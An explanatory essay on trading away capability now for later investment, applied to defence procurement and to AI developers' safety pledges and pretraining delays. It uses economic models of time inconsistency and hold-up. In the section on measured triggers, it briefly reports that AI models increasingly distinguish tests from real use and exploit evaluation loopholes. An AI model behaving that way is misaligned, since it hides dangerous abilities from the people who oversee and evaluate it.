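# Giving up capability now for safety investment later: how to design trades that survive delay

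## What is traded, and where delay enters

In a conditional trade, one party gives up a capability now in return for an investment that falls due later, when a date arrives, a project passes a milestone or a measurement crosses an agreed line. Armed forces make such trades when they retire old equipment to help pay for new. Governments have made them in arms control, and companies in takeovers. AI developers now make similar promises to hold back work on more powerful systems for the sake of safety work. The investment often comes late, and the party that has already given up its capability has little left to bargain with.

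Suppose an air force retires an ageing radar aircraft in year 0 so that the money spent on its crews, fuel and repairs can help buy a successor due in year 5. The successor arrives in year 9. The capability gap (the period after an old capability goes and before its replacement works) is therefore nine years instead of the planned five, and the slip (the time by which the later programme overruns its agreed date) is four years. The savings still begin in year 0 as planned, so the delay affects only the replacement.

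Britain made a trade much like this in 2021. In a defence paper that March, the government announced that it would retire the E-3D Sentry, a radar aircraft in service since 1991, later that year and introduce its replacement, the E-7A Wedgetail, in 2023. It also cut the Wedgetail order from five aircraft to three, Janes reported. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *E-3D Sentry retrospective*, the defence secretary was willing to accept a two-year gap, but by the time of that article, initial operating capability (the point at which a unit can use and maintain the equipment in some minimal form) was already expected in 2024. In April 2025 the head of the defence ministry's procurement body told a parliamentary committee that it would be 2026 (Shephard Media, *UK delays E-7 Wedgetail initial operational capability to 2026*). When the first aircraft reached its Scottish base, Boeing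 still had to finish testing it and hand it over (Forces News, *RAF's first 'eyes in the sky' aircraft lands*). In October 2026, Spray (2026) reported in *RAF's E-7 Wedgetail advances with two aircraft in testing* that the aircraft would enter service later that year. On that schedule, the gap will have lasted about five years.

Long waits like this are common in defence. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, covers 75 of the Pentagon's major acquisition programmes. The 43 that had reached initial operating capability took 11 years on average to get there. Another 17 had not reached it and expected to need more than 12. Six programmes have no new date, so the average excludes them and understates the wait. A successor due in year 5 may also never arrive. A light tank, a frigate and a control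 system for GPS satellites each spent between five and 13 years in development before officials cancelled them, cut them back or recommended cancellation.

### The parts of the trade

Every trade of this kind has the same parts, whatever the field.

| Part | What it is | In the aircraft example |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | The party that gives up capability | The air force |
| Funder | The party that owes the later investment | The defence ministry |
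| Sacrifice | What the giver gives up | Radar patrols, from year 0 |
| Follow-on programme | The later work or purchase that the giver expects in return | The successor aircraft |
| Trigger | The date, milestone or measured condition that makes an obligation fall due | The start of year 5 |
| Release condition | What must happen before the giver may take back the capability it gave up | None |
| Judge | Whoever decides whether the trigger has arrived | The ministry |

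The air force has bargained badly in the last two rows. It has no right to its old aircraft in year 6, and the ministry itself judges whether it has kept its word.

A small case from US Air Force repair depots shows why it matters who judges delay. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays* describes a policy that lets officials revise a repair's target date after the work is finished. The service then grades its depots against the revised dates. The GAO, whose audit the article covers, concluded that this method does not fully reflect delays. The revisions may be honest, since mechanics do find corrosion and cracks that were not in the work order. But delays look shorter when the people responsible for them can change the target date afterwards, and the same would be true of any promise whose funder controls the due date.

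The organisation that gives up capability may also be the one that funds the later investment. For years the US Air Force has argued that it must retire its 32 oldest F-22 fighters, which it uses for training and tests, to free money for modernisation. It would both lose the jets and owe the modernisation. This trade had an outside check. When TWZ's *Ditching Older F-22s Risks Creating Capability Gaps, New Costs* appeared, the law barred the service from disposing of any F-22 before the end of fiscal year 2027, and GAO had complained that the Air Force had not documented how it would train and test without the older jets. Most AI pledges have the same structure, since the company that slows down also owes the safety work, but they usually lack an outside check.

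### What an AI developer has to give up

The AI cases use several terms as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them. Today's AI models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. *Pretraining* is the first and most expensive stage of that learning. The developer feeds a model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, from which it picks up general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Compute*, short for computational resources, means those chips and the software and data centres around them. A developer needs it both to train models and to run them for customers. *Alignment* is a model's propensity to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment research tries to produce that propensity and check for it.

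A developer mainly has compute and skilled staff to trade, because both can be used for either capability or safety work. For example, a chip running an alignment experiment is unavailable for training a stronger model during that time.

It is hard to say how much capability a developer gives up by delaying pretraining, because pretraining is not the only source of progress. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from *post-training*, in which the developer refines the pretrained model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and from extra compute at the time of use. A developer that postpones pretraining can still make progress in these ways, so its sacrifice is real but smaller than the word "pause" suggests.

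### Three arrangements that look alike

Public discussion tends to lump together three quite different bargains, all of which a headline can describe as slowing down for safety.

The aircraft example is the conditional trade in the strict sense, in which the giver gives up capability now in return for investment later. Every year of delay leaves it with neither the capability it had nor the investment it was promised.

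A developer may instead *keep its capability now and promise to stop later* if some condition comes true. This is called an if-then commitment: if our models reach a stated level of danger, then we will take a stated safety step. Safety frameworks, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025 by the count of Bengio and colleagues, are usually built from such commitments. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives a very bare example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The developer gives up nothing when it makes such a promise. Delay does harm when the trigger is slow to fire, because the developer keeps benefiting from the capability until then, and in Amodei's version the trigger is a change in the company's own opinion. Most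 if-then commitments also depend on a safety programme, because the safeguards have to exist by the time the models reach the stated level of danger. If the models reach it first, the developer must either stop or change the level.

The remaining arrangement is *a continuing share of resources*, moved from capability work to safety work and left there. In late 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and other safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Under this arrangement, neither side delivers everything before the other has delivered anything. A late start leaves a shortfall. Suppose a developer promises a tenth of its compute to safety research from January, but the transfer begins only in July. By the end of December, the safety teams have had a twentieth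 of the year's compute. The developer could have made up the difference by giving a fifth from July onwards, whereas an air force cannot make up for four years without radar aircraft. But the developer cannot go back and use the missing experiments on models it trained in the spring.

The three are easy to confuse because one announcement can contain them all. In the essay in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe development, he also disclosed that it had put off pretraining its next model, and Rojas found the staff transfer in the same text. The title of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covers only the delay. Anyone checking later whether the company kept its word must check each one separately, because it could start pretraining on time and still send the hundred employees back a month afterwards.

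### Dates, milestones and measurements

Triggers come in three types:

- A date: the ministry must pay for the successor on 1 January of year 5.
- A milestone: the ministry must pay when the prototype completes its flight tests.
- A measured condition: the developer must stop training when its model passes a set score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge.

A date is the easiest thing to check, but it gives no information about the work. According to GAO's annual assessment, two programmes officially pushed back initial operating capability by more than 12 months over the past year. Eight others delayed the tests, reviews and production decisions that have to come first, but kept the same official delivery date. An outsider who watches only the final date is the last to learn of such delays.

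Milestones give earlier warning, but tying a payment to one can delay the payment without anyone breaking a promise. If a payment depends on the flight tests and they run two years late, the payment moves back two years too.

Measured conditions are attractive in AI because the danger depends on what a model can do, not on when someone trains it. But they need a test, a threshold and a tester, and any of these can fail. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The trigger would then fail to activate even though the condition had been met.

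In practice, promises mix these types. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei announced the delay. That paragraph gives a month (January instead of November) and a purpose (a higher standard of alignment and of security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model), but no test of whether Anthropic has reached that standard. *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (Exame, 2026), a Brazilian report, adds that Anthropic may extend the delay and that smaller-scale research continues. So January looks more like a forecast than a deadline, and the real release condition is the company's judgement that its safeguards are good enough.

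### What the giver can take back

Only some sacrifices are reversible. A developer that has not started a training run can start it tomorrow, but a service that has scrapped its aircraft and dispersed their crews cannot restore that capability at a reasonable price. The crews may matter as much as the aircraft. The Royal Aeronautical Society's article mentions in passing that a number of skilled operators moved to the Sentry when Britain withdrew its Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2010. Restoring the aircraft would not bring back people who have found other work.

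Even if a developer can reverse a sacrifice, it can't recover the lost time. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

Reversibility can help or hurt a trade, depending on who funds the safety work. If the funder is a separate party, a giver that can take its capability back can threaten to do so when the funding is late. If the same company gives up the capability and funds the safety work, it has no one to threaten, and reversibility only makes its pledge easier to abandon. An irreversible sacrifice is more convincing, but it leaves the giver more exposed if the funding is late.

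### Slips nobody chose and slips the funder chose

The Wedgetail seems to have run late by mistake. Airforce Technology reports that Britain's National Armaments Director blamed the "very significant delays" on early assumptions that the British aircraft would closely match the version Australia already flew. On that account, nobody gained from the delay.

The Brimstone 3 missile is different, at least by the government's account. Ministers had forecast that it would be ready for use in November 2026. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, then said that the Typhoon fighter would not get it until 2027 because changed priorities had moved the effort to the Protector drone. UA.News' *Brimstone 3 missile deployment on Typhoon fighters delayed until 2027*, which relays the UK Defence Journal, also mentions that the government's projects watchdog had earlier rated the programme "red". Pollard's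 answer is therefore consistent with two explanations: the ministry may have freely preferred the drone, or the missile may have been in trouble and the drone was the part that could still succeed.

Outsiders often cannot tell the two kinds of slip apart, because in both cases a date moves and the funder gives a reason. The funder holds the budgets, staffing records and test results, and has some interest in which reason people believe. The distinction itself is also blurry. GAO lists immature technology, faulty software and poor test results among the causes of delay, and it found that 18 of 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. A slip that looks like bad luck in year 7 may therefore result from a decision in year 1 to start with technology that was not ready.

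AI developers are even harder to assess, since the relevant facts are who works on what and which chips run which jobs. In September 2026, after an earlier round of slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Pacing means slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up. He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, and an outsider can hardly be more certain than that. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access like an employee's. They could in principle find out whether a safety project was late because the work proved hard or because its staff had been moved to the next product launch.

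## Why a promise of later investment loses its force

A funder can make a promise in good faith, learn nothing new afterwards, and still prefer to break it when the payment falls due. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. The plan that was best when the funder made it is no longer best when the funder has to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows how the problem arises for governments, with a flood plain as one example. The government would rather nobody lived there, but if people build houses there anyway, dams and levees become worth their cost. People expect this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams. Announcing beforehand that there will be no dams achieves little, because everyone knows the government will want them once the houses are standing.

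The mathematics is short. Let x₁ and x₂ be the public's decisions in two periods, π₂ the government's policy in period 2, and S the social objective. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect. A government that plans everything at the start chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁) = 0.

The first bracket is the policy's effect in period 2. The rest is its effect through what people did in period 1 because they expected it. By period 2 that earlier behaviour can't be changed, so a government that now does whatever is best sets only the first bracket to zero. Its choice matches the policy that was best in advance only if the later policy had no influence on earlier behaviour, or if that influence made no difference to S.

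In a conditional trade, x₁ is the giver's sacrifice and π₂ is the funder's investment. Before the air force retires its radar aircraft, the ministry has two reasons to promise a successor. It wants the new aircraft, and the promise persuades the air force to give up the old ones. Afterwards, the old fleet is gone whether or not the ministry pays, so only the value of the new aircraft can justify their cost. The ministry may well decide to buy fewer of them, or to buy them later.

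Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when policymakers consider the entire future at every step. It arises because no mechanism makes later policymakers count the effect of their choices on what people decided earlier. Replacing a careless minister with a far-sighted one would therefore not solve the problem.

### Present bias

Short-sightedness weakens the promise further. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) models people who multiply benefits and costs by 1 if they come now, by βδ if they come next year, by βδ² the year after, and so on. Here δ is the ordinary yearly discount factor, and β is an extra discount on everything that comes later than now. When β is below 1, people discount a one-year delay more if it starts now than if it starts later. Economists call this *present bias*.

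Suppose an investment costs 100 in year 3 and returns 130 in year 4, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95. (Laibson used β = 0.6 to draw an illustrative curve, so it is not a measurement of anyone's impatience.)

| Seen from | Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Invest in year 3 | 0.6 × (−0.95³ × 100 + 0.95⁴ × 130) | +12.1 |
| Year 3 | Invest now | −100 + 0.6 × 0.95 × 130 | −25.9 |
| Year 3 | Invest in year 4 instead | 0.6 × (−0.95 × 100 + 0.95² × 130) | +13.4 |

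In year 0 both the cost and the return lie ahead, so β reduces them by the same proportion and the investment looks worthwhile. By year 3 the cost is immediate, so β reduces only the return. Waiting a year puts the cost back in the future, where β reduces it too, and the investment looks worthwhile again. In year 4 the investor faces the same choice, −25.9 for investing now against +13.4 for waiting a year, and puts it off again.

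With no present bias (β = 1), investing in year 3 would be worth 23.5 and waiting a year 22.3, so the investor would go ahead. Because the gap is small, a much milder bias would also cause delay. If the investor expects to act next year, any β below about 0.99 makes waiting look better.

People differ in that expectation. Laibson's consumers foresee that they will change their minds, so they look for a commitment device, an arrangement made now that penalizes or prevents a later change of course. An investor with the same foresight would give up as much as 12.1 in year 0 to be bound, while one without it would see no need for such an arrangement.

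An organisation can behave as if β were below 1 even if everyone in it is patient. For example, a minister who expects to leave office in year 3 takes the political blame for the spending, and a successor gets the credit in year 4.

### How long a slip can a promise survive?

Take an organisation that has given up a capability, owes itself an investment, and learns that the follow-on programme will finish k months late. If it keeps its promise, it pays the remaining cost of the investment, c, and goes without the capability for k extra months at a cost of h a month. If it breaks the promise, it stops paying and takes the capability back, but it loses its deposit D (an asset that a third party holds against a breach) and the value R of its reputation and future dealings. Keeping the promise is the cheaper course when

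c + hk ≤ D + R.

The promise can therefore survive a delay of at most (D + R − c)/h. With c = 40, h = 3, D = 20 and R = 35, that is five months. If going without the capability costs 6 a month instead of 3, the limit falls to two and a half months. The same formula applies to an AI developer's pledge, where h will tend to rise while competitors keep working.

When the funder is a separate party, k drops out of its calculation. The air force bears the loss from each month without radar patrols, so the ministry compares only c with D + R. The ministry loses nothing by delaying unless the agreement penalizes it for delay.

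The condition is crude because it ignores whatever the funder gains from the investment itself, so c should be a net cost. The present-biased investor above sees a net cost of 25.9 in year 3. A penalty of that size would stop the investor from dropping the project altogether, but it would take a penalty of 39.3 to stop the investor from postponing it to the next year.

The condition also leaves out discounting. The costs on the left begin at once, but much of R arrives over years of later dealings. A decision-maker with β = 0.6 would count an R of 35 as only 21, which would cut the time the promise could survive from five months to about ten days.

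It also treats k as known, which it rarely is. Suppose the programme's managers announce a delay of four months, then another four, then four more. At each announcement the organisation compares 40 + 12 with 55 and keeps waiting, because it can't recover the months it has already waited. A series of optimistic forecasts can therefore lead it to wait a year, although it would have refused a year's delay announced at the start.

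R is the softest number of all. A breach that nobody can detect costs no reputation, and one with a good excuse costs little.

The law limits D, even though it looks firmer. Laibson notes that American courts let a contract fix damages that reflect the other side's likely losses, but generally refuse to enforce a penalty meant to deter a breach. His example is a saver who promises to hand money to an outside agent for safekeeping. The agent loses nothing if the saver fails to pay, so the contract can't effectively bind the saver. A company that promises the public to fund its own safety work is in a similar position, because it is hard to name a party with a provable loss. A court may therefore refuse to enforce a deposit big enough to satisfy the condition.

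### Bargaining after the capability has gone

Time inconsistency matters more because the giver usually can't push back later. Economists call this problem *hold-up*: once one party has made an investment it cannot undo, the other can insist on better terms. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, start from an extreme version. A seller spends money on something that benefits a buyer, no court can verify the spending or the benefit, and the buyer can enjoy the benefit without paying. The buyer then has no reason to pay. The seller foresees this and invests nothing, even though both would gain from a deal.

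Giving up a capability first weakens the giver's bargaining position. Suppose an air force agrees to scrap a radar fleet worth 60 to it in return for a ministry's promise of a successor worth 100. Before it scraps the fleet, the air force can refuse any offer worth less than 60 and keep what it has. Afterward it has nothing to fall back on, so it will accept a successor worth 20 if the ministry offers no more.

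This shift in bargaining power is most severe when a party gives up what it could have used to enforce the promise. A state that surrenders weapons in return for later aid also loses part of its ability to demand that aid. The other side may sincerely promise to be generous, but it will decide how generous to be when it is in a stronger position than when it made the promise.

### Paying in instalments

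Pitchford and Snyder's solution is to split the exchange into instalments. The seller invests a little, then invests again only after the buyer has seen that instalment and paid for it. If the buyer ever fails to pay, the seller stops investing for good. The buyer will pay for an instalment as long as it expects to gain at least as much from the rest of the relationship as it would save by not paying. In the condition above, instalments make c small, while R includes every instalment still to come.

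In one worked example, the ideal total investment and the ideal gain are both 1, and after each instalment there is a one-in-ten chance that outside events end the relationship. If the investment has to be made in a lump sum, the seller invests nothing. With instalments, the seller invests 0.20 at once, which secures 70 per cent of the ideal gain. By the fifth instalment the total is 0.49 and the gain is 91 per cent of the ideal. The total never passes 0.81. The first five instalments are roughly 0.20, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. They have to shrink because the buyer has less and less future business to lose by breaking the deal.

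A sequence of instalments is weakest at its end. If both sides know that the tenth instalment is the last, the buyer has nothing to lose by refusing to pay for it, so the seller withholds it. The ninth then becomes the last, and the same reasoning eliminates every instalment back to the first. Pitchford and Snyder avoid this by leaving the number of instalments open. A trade that must end, such as the replacement of a fixed number of aircraft, needs another way to secure its final payment, and this is where a deposit helps most. Samejima studied a related game of alternating contributions and found that a party able to commit itself to the final payment gains a great advantage by doing so, even though the offer looks generous.

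Trading in instalments also relies on each piece being useful by itself. Admati and Perry's *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991) examines projects that yield a benefit only when complete. Two partners take turns contributing, and neither can recover what it has put in. Worthwhile projects may then go unfinished. The outcome is efficient if the partners instead make pledges that they have to honour only once the pledges cover the full cost. A partly built radar aircraft can't detect anything, so a ministry and an air force that trade pieces of an old fleet for pieces of a new one could end up with neither. It is safer to collect binding pledges for the whole new fleet before retiring any of the old one.

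Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and irreversibility*, studied two players who can each raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. Cooperation rises slowly and, when payoffs vary smoothly, settles below the efficient level. The shortfall shrinks toward zero as the players become more patient, but this helps little when the promise was weak because the players were impatient.

### Deadlines when only one side sees the work

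All of these schemes need both sides to see whether an instalment has arrived. In research and weapons development, often only the people running the programme know whether it has made progress. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, asked what deadline suits such a case. In their model, a principal pays a project's running costs and can shut it down, while an agent does the work and can secretly divert the money for its own use. The project needs two breakthroughs. Only the agent sees the first, but everyone can see the second, which completes the project.

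Green and Taylor's model fits a conditional trade only loosely. The party giving up capability is the principal, and the funder running the follow-on programme is the agent. Green and Taylor's principal pays for the work and can stop the project, whereas the giver goes without capability and has the right to take it back.

A single fixed deadline works badly when a project needs two breakthroughs. Suppose each takes ten months on average. With two months left, a team that has made the first has about an 18 per cent chance of finishing in time, but a team that has made neither has less than a 2 per cent chance and does better by diverting the money. Adding a fixed deadline for the first breakthrough does not help, because a team that misses it will claim to have met it.

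Green and Taylor's best contract uses a *soft deadline*. The principal guarantees funding up to a certain date, then asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If the agent says yes, it gets a fairly short, hard deadline for completing the project. Otherwise it goes on probation, during which the principal may end the project at random, at a constant rate, until the agent reports progress and gets the same short deadline. An agent gains little by falsely claiming a breakthrough, because it will probably miss the deadline that follows, and hiding a breakthrough risks cancellation with no benefit. Making the report slightly burdensome to file also helps the principal.

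Green and Taylor know of no procurement contracts that include lotteries, but they point out that American research funders leave the penalty for late reports vague, which has some of the same effect. The scheme works only if the principal can commit to cancelling at random, and a giver may have no right to cancel anything. Without that right, asking for progress reports mostly encourages the other party to report good news. In a 2006 survey that Green and Taylor cite, 86 per cent of software practitioners said they had come across false reports.

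### Why late projects get more money

Threats of cancellation are also weak because carrying them out often makes no sense when the time comes. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models a bank that funds good projects, which take one period, and poor ones, which take two. Each period costs the bank 1, and the bank cannot tell the projects apart until it has paid for the first period. Suppose a poor project returns 1.5 if the bank funds it to the end. It loses 0.5 overall, so the bank would never knowingly have started it. But once the bank has spent the first 1, spending another 1 brings in 1.5, so it keeps funding the project. Managers of poor projects know this, so they apply for funding.

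This is partly good news for a giver who is waiting for a replacement. Because the c in the condition is only the *remaining* cost, a funder that has already spent most of the money has less reason to walk away, and a late programme may still arrive. But officials who expect a rescue have little reason to choose a schedule they can meet at the outset, so the delays grow longer.

Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money among banks, so that the first bank can't refinance a project alone. A second bank must provide the rest and take a share of the proceeds, which gives the first bank less reason to supervise the project closely and so lowers the return. Once the return drops below 1, refinancing loses money, so no bank does it, and managers of poor projects stop applying. But good projects that pay off slowly also lose their funding, and these could easily include long-term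 safety research.

Feng, Westerfield and colleagues found that after a late setback, the sponsor does best to choose at random between cancelling the project and extending it. A project can therefore run far past its schedule and still be cancelled, much like the American light tank and frigate that GAO audited. A sponsor that cannot commit to choosing at random just grants more time.

The definition of "finished" can change as a project proceeds. *Project Design with Limited Commitment and Teams* (Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang, 2013) describes a manager who must approve a team's work but can fix her requirements only when the project is close to completion. As the work advances, she has an incentive to ask for more. Partners' preferences can also diverge. In *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision* (Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert, 2016), two partners of unequal efficiency contribute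 to one project, and as it proceeds, the more efficient partner wants a smaller final project while the other wants a larger one. A release condition such as "when the safeguards are good enough" leaves room for both changes.

### What happened when savers bound themselves

Most of the work above is theory. The best-known tests of commitment devices involve people saving money. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) ran one with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 of the bank's existing and former clients, having randomly assigned 842 to be offered a new account, 466 to a marketing visit that encouraged them to save in their ordinary accounts, and 469 to a control group with no visit. The new account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one. It differed only in that clients chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw until they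 reached it, except in emergencies such as illness or a death in the family.

The bank made the offer to 710 people, and 202 of them (28 per cent) opened an account. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open one, which fits Laibson's idea that some people anticipate their own weakness. Among men the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

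After 12 months, savings in the group assigned to the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, or roughly 80 per cent of what clients had held at the start. This difference is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the average gain over the marketing group, 288 pesos, is not significant even at that level. A more reliable result is that people assigned to the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely than the marketing group to have increased their savings at all.

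The lock on the savings accounts stopped people from taking money out but didn't require them to put more in. A year later, half the accounts still held only the 100-peso opening minimum, and only two of the 202 clients had signed up for automatic transfers. A giver that makes its sacrifice irreversible is in much the same position as these savers, because the investment still depends on someone choosing to make it.

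Under Save More Tomorrow, an American scheme that Ashraf and colleagues describe, workers agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. They could back out, but most didn't, and participants' saving rose from 3.5 per cent of their income to 13.6 per cent over 40 months. Joining was voluntary, so some of that rise may reflect who joined. Still, the design suggests that a funder will find it easier to pledge part of next year's budget growth than to cut something it already pays for.

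None of this transfers neatly to a ministry or a company. The Philippine savers set aside small sums for Christmas, school fees and house repairs, and the bank that enforced the restriction had no stake in whether they changed their minds. An organisation can replace the people who made the promise, rewrite its own rules, or lobby whoever enforces the restriction. Its delays may also have nothing to do with impatience, since Kydland and Prescott's policymakers break their plans without being impatient. But an organisation can do things that a saver can't, such as give an outside body a veto over its budget. The savings experiment gives some reason to think that a restriction enforced by someone else changes behaviour when about $8 is at stake, but it doesn't estimate how large a deposit would hold a company to a promise worth billions.

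## Retiring aircraft and ships before their replacements arrive

The US Air Force already works under an outside veto of that kind, because Congress can forbid it to retire aircraft. The Air Force wants to retire many of them now and spend the savings on their successors, arguing that old fleets tie up money, mechanics and aircrew that newer ones need. Defence officials call this *divest to invest*, and it is a conditional trade in the strict sense. The Air Force is the giver, and the funder's role is split between the Pentagon, which requests money each year, and Congress, which decides whether to provide it.

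Retiring an aircraft or ship early saves money immediately, but its replacement needs new money every year for about a decade, and in any of those years the money can go to something else. Sometimes Congress doesn't pass a regular defence budget and instead passes a continuing resolution, which broadly repeats the previous year's funding. This makes it hard to fund a programme that needs more money than it received the year before. In fiscal 2025 the armed forces spent an entire year under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

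The savings may not reach the successor either. Suppose a mission has a budget of 100 a year, the old fleet costs 80 a year, and a successor will cost 300. The remaining 20 a year would pay for the successor in 15 years. Retiring half the old fleet would free another 40 a year and cut the wait to five years. But if someone higher up spends that 40 on another mission, the successor still takes 15 years, and the service has half a fleet in the meantime. Most of the argument over early retirement is about which of these outcomes will happen.

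For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Air Force asked to retire 149 aircraft and buy at least 108. The main retirements would be the last 23 U-2 spy planes, nearly half the remaining A-10 attack jets, 20 KC-135 tankers and 16 older transport aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Fleet, Half of A-10s Would Retire*. Fifteen new tankers would replace the 20 old ones, but the service did not say what might replace the U-2. The fleet would shrink even though the total request was 38 per cent above the 2026 budget. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the request went beyond the trade-off between modernisation and readiness.

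### The E-3 and its uncertain successor

The US Air Force also flies the Sentry, the radar aircraft that Britain retired in 2021, under the name E-3. In 2022 it formally chose the E-7 Wedgetail to replace part of its E-3 fleet. It planned to start with two prototypes and have production aircraft enter service in 2027, according to The War Zone's *E-7 Wedgetail Radar Jet Program Cancellation Reversal Advances In Congress*. Meanwhile, it retired E-3s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *If America Wants Airpower, It Needs to Invest in Its Air Force*, an advocacy piece, notes that the main E-3 base in Oklahoma lost half its aircraft. By late 2025 the service had 16 E-3s.

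The E-7's target for initial operating capability then slipped from 2027 to 2032, according to 45eNord.ca's *Dans une tournure ironique des événements, la Maison Blanche veut attaquer le* (2026). In June 2025 the Pentagon proposed to cancel the aircraft in the fiscal 2026 budget. Officials cited the delays, a rise in the cost of each aircraft from $588 million to $724 million, and doubts that a converted airliner could survive in a war with China. They wanted to buy more E-2D Hawkeyes, smaller radar aircraft that the Navy flies from carriers, and eventually to do most of the work from space.

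The doubts about survival were reasonable, but they apply to any crewed radar aircraft, including the Hawkeye. The Air Force also did not expect to track targets continuously from orbit until the early 2030s at the earliest. It had already relied on a future space-based system once, in 2018, when it gave up on a successor aircraft for the E-8 JSTARS, which tracked vehicles on the ground. The last E-8 flew in 2023, and two years later there was still no working replacement, according to the magazine's commentary.

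Congress kept the E-7 programme. Its authorisation bill, which sets policy, approved $846.7 million for the aircraft, Breaking Defense (2025) reported, but as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 NDAA* explains, such an act doesn't provide money. The appropriations law provided $1.1 billion and prohibited the Pentagon from ending the programme, according to FlightGlobal's *US E-7 Wedgetail prototypes advance despite Pentagon opposition* (2026).

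Even so, the Pentagon could still delay. Meink said in February 2026 that the Air Force would build the two prototypes, as the law required. Congress had also asked for a plan to move to the next stage of development, but he said, "Deliver a plan does not mean we're going to put it in the budget." The Air Force had again left the E-7 out of its own budget request for the following year.

War with Iran changed the Pentagon's mind about buying the E-7. On 27 March 2026 Iran struck an air base in Saudi Arabia and destroyed an E-3 on the ground. Photographs located by Lendon, Yee and Bordeaux, in *Destruction of vital US radar aircraft could hamper ability to spot Iran* (2026), show the tail broken off and the radar dome lying beside it. One analyst they interviewed estimated that an E-3 could spot an Iranian drone launched 200 miles away about 85 minutes sooner than a radar on the ground. In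 May Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that he had asked for the E-7 money after all (Camargos Pereira, *Pentagon confirms it will continue with the acquisition of E-7 Wedgetails*, 2026).

In June, the White House asked for $1.55 billion for the E-7. It proposed to take $899 million from a classified Air Force account and $651 million from the Navy's budget for Hawkeyes, which the Pentagon had offered as a stopgap a year earlier. The House Appropriations Committee accepted the E-7 spending but restored the Hawkeye money, according to Military Times' *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye* (2026). The E-7 money pays for prototypes and development. All seven E-7s on contract are development aircraft, and the committee has asked the Air Force how many it ultimately needs, at what cost and by when.

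It's unclear how much Congress contributed to the rescue. Military Times credits the war, and the timing supports that. But without the ban on termination, the Pentagon could have ended the prototype contract months before the first Iranian strike, leaving less to revive. The ban did not prevent all the damage. In November 2025, a group of NATO countries abandoned its own E-7 purchase, citing Washington's apparent lack of confidence in the aircraft.

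### What the Air Force left out about the F-22

The Air Force asked to retire its 32 oldest F-22s, a version known as Block 20, before it had worked out what it would lose. It estimated that retiring them would save about $1.8 billion between fiscal 2024 and 2028, and it wanted to put money into newer aircraft, including the fighter that will eventually replace the F-22. GAO's *F-22 Aircraft* (2024) examined the budget papers and the legislative proposal behind the request.

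Training was the largest omission. Thirty of the 32 jets train new pilots, who do more than 90 per cent of their initial basic F-22 flying in them. Without these jets, the Air Force would have to borrow newer F-22s from combat units. A combat unit generally keeps 24 aircraft so that 12 are fit to fly at any time. The Air Force's papers noted that units might drop to 18 aircraft, which would leave nine fit to fly at the same rate. The papers did not say whether the service would accept that or pay for more maintenance. New pilots also land hard, so the newer jets would wear out faster.

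The service had no documented plan for covering the years until the new fighter was ready, and it had given no public date for when that would be. It also had not explained how it would carry out the tests that two of the old jets supported. The $1.8 billion savings figure left out the costs of retiring the jets. Storing them would cost at least $2.8 million a year, which is trivial compared with the savings. The cost of extra maintenance on the newer jets might be significant, but nobody had estimated it.

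The Air Force replied that it had been told to accept near-term risk to modernise for a later conflict with China, and that the Block 20 could not fight in that conflict. GAO answered that the plan would turn jets that could fight China into trainers. The Air Force's reply is a good reason to choose the Block 20 if it has to retire some F-22s, but it doesn't show how much money would be left for the successor, which the trade was meant to fund.

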